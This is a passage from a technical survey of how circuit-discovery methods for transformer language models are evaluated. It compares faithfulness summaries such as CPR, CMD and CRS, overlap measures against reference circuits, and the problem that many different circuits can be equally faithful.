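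Arora and colleagues themselves object that overshoot at one circuit size can offset failure at another, and that large circuits dominate CPR. They therefore add a score called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic axis. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of model and task in the validation set, with edges as the components.

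| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| MAttr | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| MAttr, small budgets drawn more often, simpler optimizer | 5.89 | 0.94 |
| Edge Pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 |

MAttr's CPR is four times EAP-IG's, but EAP-IG is clearly ahead on compactness. MAttr's training makes all budgets equally likely, so only about one step in a hundred uses a circuit with less than 1% of the edges, and MAttr is rarely trained at the sizes where compactness is hardest to achieve. A second version draws budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale and catches up with EAP-IG on compactness. Edge Pruning beats EAP-IG on CPR but has by far the lowest compactness in the table, so CPR alone would mislead a reader about how well its small circuits work.

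### Two curves and a third summary

*Slaying the Hydra* shows that summarizing the curves differently can reverse which method scores better, even when both curves are sensible. In the previous section's example of subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one method's curve rises early, while the other's stays at zero up to about 1% of the heads and then overshoots.

| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
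| Early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late, overshooting | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The late curve wins on both of MIB's summaries, which give little weight to its failure at tiny sizes. The early curve wins on the circuit recognition score (CRS), which the paper introduces to reward methods whose small circuits already work:

CRS = Σ w_j · min(1, f(ℓ_j)) / Σ w_j

The sum runs over the measured sizes ℓ_1 to ℓ_J, and f is faithfulness. The weight w_j is the local spacing of the sizes on a logarithmic axis. For the first and last sizes, it is the distance to the only neighbour, and for the sizes between them, it is half the distance between the two neighbours.

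CRS gives each of MIB's ten circuit sizes either 9% or 11% of the total weight. The four smallest sizes together get 39%, so a curve that is 0 at those sizes and at least 1 from 2% upward scores 0.61, close to the late curve's 0.59. In CPR and CMD, the same four failures worsen the score by only 0.014.

The whole model still adds about 0.09 to every CRS, which is less than the 0.25 it adds to CPR. The logarithmic axis also makes the result depend on where measurement begins. If MIB's measurements started at 1% of the model instead of 0.1%, most of the late curve's disadvantage would disappear.

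The cap at 1 prevents overshoot at one circuit size from offsetting failure at another, but it also gives a circuit that overshoots the same score as a perfect copy of the model. There is no lower limit, so negative scores still pull the average down. CRS therefore measures how soon a ranking recovers the model's level of performance, but not whether the circuit stays at that level as it grows.

### Overshoot in the comparison of MAttr and JuntaLearner

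*Slaying the Hydra* also compares its method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. The components are attention heads, MLPs and the input embedding. JuntaLearner was run once per combination, with no tuning except the choice of training objective, which was based on IOI in GPT-2 small. The MAttr circuits were the ones Arora and colleagues had released.

MAttr leads on CPR. When the researchers split each area at f = 1, they found that most of this lead came from the part above the line. On CMD, JuntaLearner leads by a wide margin. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12, so their average CMDs are 0.24 and 0.92. The random edge rankings that Mueller and colleagues tested average about 0.73, so by this measure MAttr is a worse guide to the model's behaviour than a random ranking.

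The sum of 1.0 may even be too favorable. On a single curve, CMD can't be smaller than CPR − 0.999. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.06 for node circuits on the test set, which would lower the sum to about −0.7 or less. The two evaluations probably differ in some detail of the circuits or averaging, but either figure supports the same conclusion about CMD.

Overshoot explains only part of MAttr's lead. MAttr's average curve also rises a little earlier than JuntaLearner's, and it wins on CRS, where overshoot doesn't raise the score. MAttr is therefore better at finding a small set of components that can do the task, while JuntaLearner's circuits are much closer to the full model across the range of sizes. JuntaLearner is also ahead on kill and net, which measure the effects of removing a circuit. MAttr's poor CMD reflects its training goal of maximizing the logit difference.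 The method accepts other training losses, so training it to match the model's output instead would probably improve its CMD a great deal.

### Choosing a summary and publishing the curve

CPR suits a search for the components that push hardest towards the right answer, for instance to strengthen a behaviour. It is a poor choice for an overall ranking of methods, because it has no upper limit and a few combinations with huge overshoot can dominate the average. It can also be unstable. Over three training runs with different random seeds, MAttr's node circuits for the harder ARC questions in Llama had an average CPR of 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43, while the standard deviation of their compactness was only 0.008.

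CMD is the better choice for explaining what the model does, including its harmful components, as long as the reader remembers that small circuits contribute little to the score. CRS and compactness suit someone who wants the smallest circuit that can do the task, although neither accounts for overshoot. CRS reflects partial recovery, while compactness is easier to interpret because it is an average accuracy.

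None of the four scores gives much weight to small circuits that match the model, though most claims to have explained a behaviour need such circuits. A score that combined the weights from CRS with the distance |1 − f| from CMD would emphasise them. Good large circuits could then no longer make up for useless small ones, and leaving out harmful components would no longer improve the score.

Papers should publish the faithfulness curve itself, which takes nine numbers per method and task at MIB's ten circuit sizes, since the tenth is always 1. Readers can compute any summary of faithfulness from these numbers, including new ones, but they can't recover the curve from its area. From the curve, they can see which method does better at a size they could realistically study, say 1% of the edges. Computing compactness also requires the circuits' accuracy at each size. A paper that follows MIB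 in ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD needs to publish both curves, because CPR and CMD are then computed on different circuits.

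## Circuits that match a reference but are not faithful

Before faithfulness curves became common, researchers mostly judged a discovery method by how much its circuit overlapped with a reference circuit that human analysts had already published. Hanna and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit can contain nearly everything in the reference and still fail at the task.

### Precision, recall and ROC curves

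Let C be the set of edges in the discovered circuit and R the set in the reference. The usual measures are

precision = |C ∩ R| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ R| / |R|

IoU = |C ∩ R| / |C ∪ R|

Precision is the share of the discovered circuit that belongs to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the method found. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either circuit. If the reference has 100 edges, the discovered circuit has 80, and they share 60, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and IoU is 0.5. The same formulas work for nodes.

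A discovered circuit can have perfect precision but low recall. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the published circuit, so its precision was 100%. But Geng and colleagues count 235 edges in the published circuit, which would put recall at about 29%.

Conmy and colleagues treated discovery as a classification problem, in which a method labels every edge of the model as in or out of the circuit. They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds and plotted recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of edges outside the reference that the method keeps. A larger area under this ROC curve means a better match with the reference. ACDC had a larger area than two older pruning methods on IOI, Greater-Than and one of the two compiled transformers. Syed and colleagues then used the same test to argue for EAP, which beat ACDC on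 two of three published circuits.

ROC curves can make a method look better than it is when the reference circuit is a small part of the model. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 of the roughly 32,500 edges in GPT-2 small. A method that finds 90% of those edges with a false positive rate of 5% would do very well on a ROC curve. But it would also keep almost 1,600 edges that aren't in the reference, so only 37% of the edges it keeps would be correct according to the reference.

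### Why researchers used overlap

Measuring overlap takes almost no computation, because comparing two lists of edges doesn't require running the model. Measuring faithfulness requires at least one run per prompt for every circuit. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their experiments in models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, computing faithfulness was the slowest step, so they could use only 100 prompts per task. Measuring overlap also doesn't require choosing an ablation method and a task metric for the evaluation.

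Researchers also trusted the published circuits because analysts had found them through long series of experiments, so a fast method that rediscovered one seemed to have found the right mechanism. Conmy and colleagues used this test but warned that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. Syed and colleagues, who also used it, added that it can't evaluate a method on a task that nobody has analysed yet.

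The edges of a reference circuit can differ between papers. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version and 963 in Geng and colleagues', probably because the two teams converted the published list of heads into edges differently. The published circuit also leaves out the MLPs, so Hanna and colleagues had to exclude MLPs when they measured overlap with it.

### Is the overlap more than chance?

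Two circuits in the same model will share some edges by accident. Hanna and colleagues test for this with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Suppose the model has N edges, one circuit has K of them, and the other consists of n edges drawn at random. The probability that they share exactly k is

P(k) = (K choose k) · (N − K choose n − k) / (N choose n)

The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for every overlap at least as large as the observed one.

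The test is very easy to pass for edges. Two random circuits of 300 edges each in GPT-2 small would share about three edges on average, and sharing eight, an IoU of less than 0.02, is significant at the 1% level. But GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes, counting the input and the logits, so two random sets of 60 nodes would share about 23, an IoU of 0.23. Reaching the same significance level takes about 31 shared nodes, an IoU of about 0.35. An edge IoU of 0.05 can therefore be far above chance even though a node IoU of 0.25 can be close to it.

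The test also treats a random circuit as a scattered set of edges. Real circuits are connected and many tasks use the same early components, so some overlap is likely even between circuits for unrelated tasks. A significant result rules out random edge selection as the explanation for the overlap, but it doesn't show that the two circuits work the same way.

### High overlap, no behaviour

Hanna and colleagues picked the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contains at least 90% of the nodes in the published circuit. Its faithfulness is 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reaches only 51%.

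The IOI circuit therefore has essentially no preference between "Mary" and "John". The 51% for Greater-Than corresponds to a probability difference of only about 0.19, less than a quarter of the full model's, because the corrupted baseline is well below zero.

Some of this failure comes from measuring recall on nodes. A circuit can have the right heads but the wrong edges between them, and its node recall would not change. The reference also lists no MLPs, so the IOI circuit could have most of the reference's heads but lack MLPs that the task needs. The 0% therefore shows that node recall can miss the difference between a working circuit and a useless one, but it doesn't show that the published circuit is wrong.

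*PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC by running parts of the computation at lower numerical precision, cites these two figures as a reason to report faithfulness alongside the older overlap scores.

Subject–verb agreement is a cleaner example because the reference circuit was found by exact activation patching in the same graph, including the MLPs. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlaps with this reference more than the EAP-IG circuit does, in both nodes and edges. But the EAP circuit has poor faithfulness, while the EAP-IG circuit and the reference both score well, so choosing between the two methods by overlap would favor the less faithful one.

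Hanna and colleagues think the likely cause is a single edge from the input to MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer. EAP scores this edge too low, while the other methods rank it highly. Suppose the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one is "The key on the cabinet". If the edge is outside the circuit, MLP 0 receives the embedding of "key" instead of "keys" and passes the result on to later layers. Those layers may contain all the right components, but much of their input is about a singular noun.

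### A chain of ten edges

In the simplest case, a behaviour depends on a chain of ten edges, each passing information to the next. If the circuit is missing the ninth edge, the node after it and everything further along receive only corrupted input. The table compares three circuits, using the chain as the reference.

| Circuit | Precision | Recall | IoU | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten edges | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Present |
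| Nine of the ten | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Absent |
| All ten, plus 90 irrelevant edges | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Present |

In the last row, IoU ranks the broken circuit far above the working one. IoU counts edges individually, so a missing edge and an unnecessary edge lower the score by similar amounts. But only the missing edge stops the behaviour, because a chain needs all its edges to work.

Pruning a circuit before measuring its overlap can expose the problem. In the broken chain, no remaining edge is on a complete path from the input to the logits, so pruning would remove every edge and reduce the overlap from 0.9 to 0. Hanna and colleagues deliberately skipped pruning when they measured overlap with the published circuits, in order to reproduce Syed and colleagues' procedure. Without pruning, edges that can't have any effect still raise the overlap score.

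However, pruning doesn't remove stranded nodes that also receive an irrelevant edge from the input. These nodes remain connected, so they still add to the overlap score. A missing edge also does less damage when a transformer has parallel routes that carry the same information. The damage from one missing edge can therefore range from none to total with the same overlap score.

### Running one task's circuit on another

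Researchers also use circuit overlap to judge whether a model handles two tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues compared overlap with a direct test, cross-task faithfulness, which runs the circuit found for one task on the prompts of another. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness.

They started with six tasks and added three that they expected to be similar to existing ones. Two are versions of Greater-Than, one about prices and one about number sequences. The third, Country–Capital, reverses the Capital–Country task by asking for "Tirana" after "Albania, whose capital". Without such similar pairs, there might have been no cases where a circuit for one task worked on another, and so no successful transfer for circuit overlap to predict.

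Overlap and cross-task faithfulness are strongly correlated, at 0.86 for node IoU and 0.83 for edge IoU. Node IoU alone accounts for 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge IoU to the regression doesn't improve on that.

The pairs at the extremes probably account for much of this correlation. Most pairs of tasks have an edge IoU of 0.05 to 0.15 and a faithfulness near zero. The Greater-Than variants and the two tasks about capitals have an edge IoU of about 0.4 and transfer well. Two clusters like these produce a high correlation even if overlap and faithfulness are unrelated within each cluster. The researchers deliberately added some of the similar tasks.

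The pairs in between are harder to predict. In the Hypernymy task, the model names a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other".

| Circuit found for | Tested on | Node IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Capital–Country | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Capital–Country | Hypernymy | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| Greater-Than (prices) | Greater-Than (sequences) | 0.64 | High |
| Greater-Than (sequences) | Greater-Than (prices) | 0.64 | High |

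Both pairs of circuits have an overlap of about 0.6, but transfer is good in both directions for one pair and very unequal for the other. IoU is symmetric, so no formula based on it alone could predict both 0.61 in one direction and 0.2 in the other.

The 0.61 is a ratio, because Hanna and colleagues divide each cross-task score by the score of the task's own circuit, which is at least 0.85. If that circuit's score is no higher than 1, 0.61 corresponds to a logit difference between about −0.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.12 for the full model. At best, then, the Hypernymy circuit weakly favours "Albania" over "Brazil". By the same calculation, the Capital–Country circuit slightly favours the wrong category on Hypernymy. The asymmetry is real, but neither circuit does the other's task well.

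### Circuit size and recall

Hanna and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to size. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, so it is more likely to contain the parts needed for another task. It is also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and gender bias.

Suppose a circuit of 1,000 edges contains every edge of a 300-edge circuit. The larger circuit can probably do the smaller one's task, unless its extra edges interfere, but the smaller one may lack most of what the larger one's task needs. Their IoU is 0.3 whichever way they are compared, the highest possible for circuits of these sizes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reports average circuit sizes of 0.71% of the model's edges for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for answering questions about coloured objects. At those sizes,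 IoU could not exceed 0.24 even if one circuit contained the other.

Recall only partly fixes this problem. It depends on the direction of the comparison, so in the example the larger circuit has a recall of 1.0 on the smaller one, while the smaller has 0.3 on the larger. When Hanna and colleagues tried recall in 2024, it reflected how much of the other circuits the Hypernymy circuit covers, but it introduced new errors by making some pairs look too similar, including Hypernymy and Greater-Than. In the 2025 experiments, recall mostly followed circuit size.

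Recall counts every edge equally, so missing a trivial edge lowers it as much as missing the edge into MLP 0. In the broken chain, recall is 0.9.

### Weighting edges by importance

Hanna and colleagues therefore suggest a measure that weights each edge by its importance, such as a weighted graph edit distance. One version puts the edge scores from two tasks on a common scale, then adds up how much each edge's score differs between them. This would also remove the need to choose a circuit size. Published circuits rarely come with edge scores, so the researchers encourage others to report them.

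In pilot experiments for the 2025 paper, such measures rated all the circuits as about equally similar. The paper attributes this to EAP and EAP-IG estimating the size of an edge's effect poorly. Syed and colleagues had found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching effects on the Docstring task. Poor estimates may not be the whole explanation, because EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on all six original tasks in GPT-2 small.

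Weighting recall by each edge's importance would help in some cases but not in others. If one edge in a reference has 91% of the total weight and nine others have 1% each, missing the heavy one reduces weighted recall to 0.09, as it should for an edge like the one into MLP 0. In the chain, however, corrupting any single edge destroys the behaviour, so all ten edges have the same weight and finding nine of them still gives a weighted recall of 0.9. I expect any measure that sums over edges to have this problem, because it ignores whether the edges form a working path. Running the circuit tests that directly.

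### Results in larger models

The 2025 study repeated the comparison in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to test whether models separate formal language skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Edge overlap was only slightly higher among formal tasks (a median IoU of 0.15) than between formal and functional tasks (0.11), and clustering the tasks by overlap did not separate the two groups. Clustering by cross-task faithfulness, however, put all five formal tasks together.

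IOI, the coloured-objects task and the box task showed the opposite pattern. Their circuits are fairly similar, with an average IoU of 0.27, but the tasks formed a much less clear group when compared by cross-task faithfulness.

Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness because it gives more credit for capturing edges with large effects. That seems right, but the edge-level evidence for a separation between formal and functional tasks is modest. The median faithfulness is 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 across the groups. Most circuits therefore can't do another task even within their own group. They also point out that a circuit may transfer well partly because it leaves out components that work against the second task.

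Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, ran a similar comparison on ten tasks in five models. They gave every circuit 2.5% of the model's edges, which removes the effect of unequal sizes on IoU. The circuits for calculating expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling them out in words overlapped little, but in Llama-3.1 8B the spelling-out circuit could do the arithmetic reasonably well.

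The fixed circuit size may partly explain this transfer. When Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.85, cross-task scores fell, especially for the spelling circuits. Spelling probably needs fewer than 2.5% of the edges, so circuits fixed at that size had room for edges that are useful for arithmetic. The researchers suggest that a few high-impact edges may support several tasks, in which case a count of shared edges would understate their importance. Removing only the shared edges could show whether the transfer depends on them.

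Geng and colleagues' results show that a circuit's size is a poor guide to its quality. For one InterpBench model, they compared circuits from several methods, each with the same number of edges as the known circuit. Circuits from EAP, the method that had looked best in the overlap tests of 2023, matched the full model's answers only 26% of the time on average, while EAP-IG's always matched them. Rai and colleagues found that 17 of their 59 EAP circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of data used to discover them, including four that scored zero or less.

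A reference circuit can also match the model poorly. On the Docstring task, the published circuit gives the model's answer 34.0% of the time in Geng and colleagues' test. Circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG average 34.5%, compared with 36.0% for ACDC and 37.2% for Edge-SP. These differences are small, but an overlap score would count every departure from the published circuit as an error, even if it improved the match with the model.

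### When overlap is informative

When two circuits come from different tasks, very low or very high overlap is a good guide to whether they can do each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits with almost nothing in common rarely can, and identical circuits must behave identically. A researcher with many pairs of tasks could reasonably use overlap to rule out the least similar pairs before running circuits on each other's tasks, which takes more compute. Within a single task, low overlap is much less informative, because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* and Bayat Makou and colleagues both found working circuits that share few edges.

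A method can also score well on overlap by finding components that faithfulness doesn't require. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scores its method by the area under the ROC curve, and attributes its good results partly to finding the negative and backup name movers in the IOI circuit. The naive IOI circuit leaves out both groups and is still faithful. Hanna and colleagues therefore suggest treating overlap with a trusted reference as a measure of completeness instead. This requires the reference itself to be complete, which is a reasonable assumption for a transformer compiled from a known program but doubtful for any circuit found by hand.

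## Circuits that are equally faithful but differ from one another

Two circuits can also share few edges and still both reproduce the model's behaviour. In the previous section's chain of ten edges, every edge was essential. Suppose instead that the model has two edges for each of the ten steps, and either one is enough. Picking one edge per step gives 2^10, or 1,024, different circuits, all perfectly faithful. Two of these circuits picked at random share five of their ten edges on average, for an IoU of about 0.33, and some pairs share none. If a circuit may also keep both edges at some steps, there are 3^10, or 59,049, perfectly faithful circuits.

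If one of the ten-edge circuits were the reference, a search that correctly found another would have a recall of about 0.5. Low overlap can therefore mean that the method failed or that the model has other equally faithful circuits.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this in trained models, using the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They grouped words into four ranges by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and matched the ranges for word length. A fifth condition mixed all four ranges in proportion to their frequency. For each of five models and five conditions, they drew three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. They used a single pruning threshold for each model, so differences between a model's circuits can't come from the threshold.

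The table gives the average edge IoU for pairs of circuits from the same frequency range and from different ranges. The last two columns give the accuracy of circuits for the two rarer ranges when tested on the two more common ones, and vice versa.

| Model | IoU, same range | IoU, different ranges | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
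| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

The frequency range has a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC keeps, and repeating the search has a much larger effect. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a frequency range appear in all three runs. Yet circuits keep 99–102% of their accuracy when tested on another run's data from the same range.

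The edges shared by all five conditions are the core that did badly in the edge-level test described earlier. In the four larger models, adding the edges that appear in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the gap between this core and the full circuit.

The ten-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose five searches each pick one of the two edges at random at every step. All five pick the same edge at a given step only one time in 16, so the edges common to all five almost never form a working circuit. But at each step, at least three searches must pick the same edge, so the edges chosen by a majority always form a working circuit.

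### Do the circuits share one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation. As evidence, they took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another. At the best layer, the four larger models then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency range. But the best layer is late (layer 21 of 24 in the largest model), when the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but gives less evidence about how they find it.

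A control experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, compared with 50% for choosing between the two rules' answers at random. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as different as these.

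Still, "the same computation" is too strong for some results. In the largest model, common-word circuits get only 71.7% of rare-word prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since ACDC keeps more edges for rare words. In a replication on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports this explanation.

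In the four larger models, pairs of circuits are also both right or both wrong on only 78–93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts would agree in this way on 79% even if their errors were unrelated, and two that are each right on 96% would agree on 92%. The circuits may therefore fail on quite different prompts.

There is good evidence that Pythia has no separate mechanism for copying rare words, but weaker evidence that it has only one route for copying. The researchers leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways. However, the earlier results showed that removing any one of the 75 circuits almost eliminates copying, and a complete second route outside the circuit would have preserved it. Any alternative routes are more likely to be detours around shared parts, such as the previous token and induction heads, which are concentrated among the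 edges common to all conditions.

### Making repeated runs agree

Some of the variation between runs comes from the way a method scores edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces conductance-based EAP (CEAP), a modified version of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. Let g_k be the gradient of the task metric with respect to an edge's activation at step k, and Δa_k the change in that activation during the step. The scores are

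EAP-IG = (total change in activation) × (average of g_k)

CEAP = Σ g_k · Δa_k

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly changes during some of them. The table adapts the paper's example of two edges whose effects add up.

| Edge | Δa at each step | g at each step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
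| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Edge A's activation moves most when it has no effect on the metric, so EAP-IG overestimates its importance and ranks it above B. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't change their order.)

To measure consistency, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a larger dataset, found a circuit from each, and averaged the Jaccard index (another name for IoU) over the six pairs of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

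However, they were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges on nearly all types of agreement sentence, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. The researchers suggest this is because both methods score edges while the whole model moves from corrupted to clean activations, whereas the faithfulness test holds most of the model at its corrupted values. They also point out that a method could get a perfect Jaccard index by returning the same circuit for every task. Agreement between runs is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether the circuit works.

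The same paper has a case where low overlap does reflect a real difference. The researchers found separate circuits in GPT-2 small for two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and an IoU of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model favours the right verb form by 0.12 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favours it by 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit favours the wrong form by 0.22. The second prompt's circuit works fairly well on the first prompt, where it favours the right form by 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the first prompt's own circuit.

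This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, and circuits for single prompts are noisy. But the paper also finds that agreement circuits in GPT-2 small fall into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words of the prompt and kept its structure fixed, while these two prompts differ in structure. The verb agrees with a distant noun in the first prompt and with the noun just before it in the second. These two kinds of agreement plausibly need different computations, even though copying a rare word and copying a common one do not.

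### Counting every circuit in a small network

Searches like these sample only a few of the circuits that might work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. They call a mechanistic explanation identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

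Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that got every validation example right.

They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, but often more than one gate fit. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

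The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last ten neurons.

These counts partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit only has to give the right answers, so adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit produces another one. A stricter score such as KL divergence would probably reject some of them. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the results to one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

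It is unclear whether a language model would have more or fewer explanations than these networks. Larger networks had more, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, and a language model is large and also uses its components for many tasks.

### Models with a built-in circuit

If many circuits are equally faithful, a published reference circuit may be only one of them. It may also be incomplete, as with the IOI circuit, which leaves unclear which MLPs the task needs. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that the published IOI circuit is not completely faithful and so may not be the one GPT-2 small uses.

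A model built around a chosen circuit provides a real answer key. Tracr, the tool behind the compiled transformers in earlier sections, translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Such models are unrealistic, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore train new transformers to implement the same circuits. They assign each node of the circuit to an attention head or MLP, leave the other components unassigned, and train on three objectives at once:

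- The transformer must give the right output.
- When training replaces an assigned component's activation with its value on another input, the output must change exactly as it would in the original circuit.
- When training does the same to an unassigned component, the output must not change.

An older version of the method lacked the last objective, and unassigned components still affected the output. InterpBench has 86 of these models, including one for a simplified IOI circuit.

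The built-in circuits are an imperfect answer key. Under resampling and mean ablation, only the circuit's nodes affect the output, but under zero ablation other nodes do too. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though they also consider zero ablation unreliable. The training intervenes on whole nodes, so the key is probably less reliable for individual edges. The training also penalizes any influence from components outside the circuit, which should leave these models with less redundancy than GPT-2 small. A method that does well on them may still handle backup components poorly.

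### Edge AUROC in MIB

Mueller and colleagues trained their own version of the InterpBench IOI model for MIB, with six layers and four heads per layer. They evaluated discovery methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for edges. Random scores should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The table shows some of the results next to the same methods' CMD (lower is better) for IOI in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Edge AUROC, built-in circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
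|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact activation patching has the best CMD in the table and the worst AUROC. EAP with mean ablation has a poor CMD but the second-best AUROC. This suggests that a method can find faithful circuits without being good at finding the true one. But the two scores come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues report no CMD for the model with the built-in circuit. Exact patching may do badly on that model by both measures, as it did by CMD on IOI in Qwen. Computing both scores on the same model would show whether they really disagree.

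The AUROC of 0.28 is also odd because exact patching used fewer prompts, and the added noise should push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than well below it. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the scores contain information about the circuit, but in the wrong order. This may be because some of the circuit's edges have large negative scores. Random scores gave an average of 0.44 over three seeds, so small differences in this column may be noise.

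Gupta and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 16 models. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, while plain EAP did poorly. They noticed that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because the models had been trained until they met their training objectives perfectly. Some of EAP's poor result may therefore come from how the models were trained.

### A summary or the mechanism

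How to interpret these disagreements depends on what a circuit is supposed to be. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. On this view, a circuit is one of several adequate summaries, and it doesn't matter if another run finds different edges. The right scores are faithfulness on new prompts, circuit size and, for anyone who wants to disable the behaviour, the removal test. Low overlap between the circuits for two conditions is not enough to infer that the conditions use different mechanisms. Testing this requires running each circuit on the other condition's prompts.

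Others want to recover the one mechanism the model actually has. For them, a faithful circuit that leaves out a working alternative is incomplete, so they need Wang and colleagues' completeness test. AUROC on models with built-in circuits is also the right way for them to choose a discovery method.

There may be a single mechanism to find even when many circuits are faithful. In the ten-step example, 1,024 ten-edge circuits are faithful, but only the full set of 20 edges is complete. That set is also minimal, for the same reason that the two interchangeable subcircuits together are minimal in Wang and colleagues' toy model. Completeness therefore identifies a single set of edges here, but it would not determine whether a neuron is an AND gate or an OR gate.

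The two aims also call for different ways of combining repeated runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. In the ten-step example, a majority vote over three runs always gives a working circuit, but it drops the alternative edge at every step. Keeping every edge found in any run would recover both edges at three-quarters of the steps on average, but in a real model it would also keep each run's mistakes.
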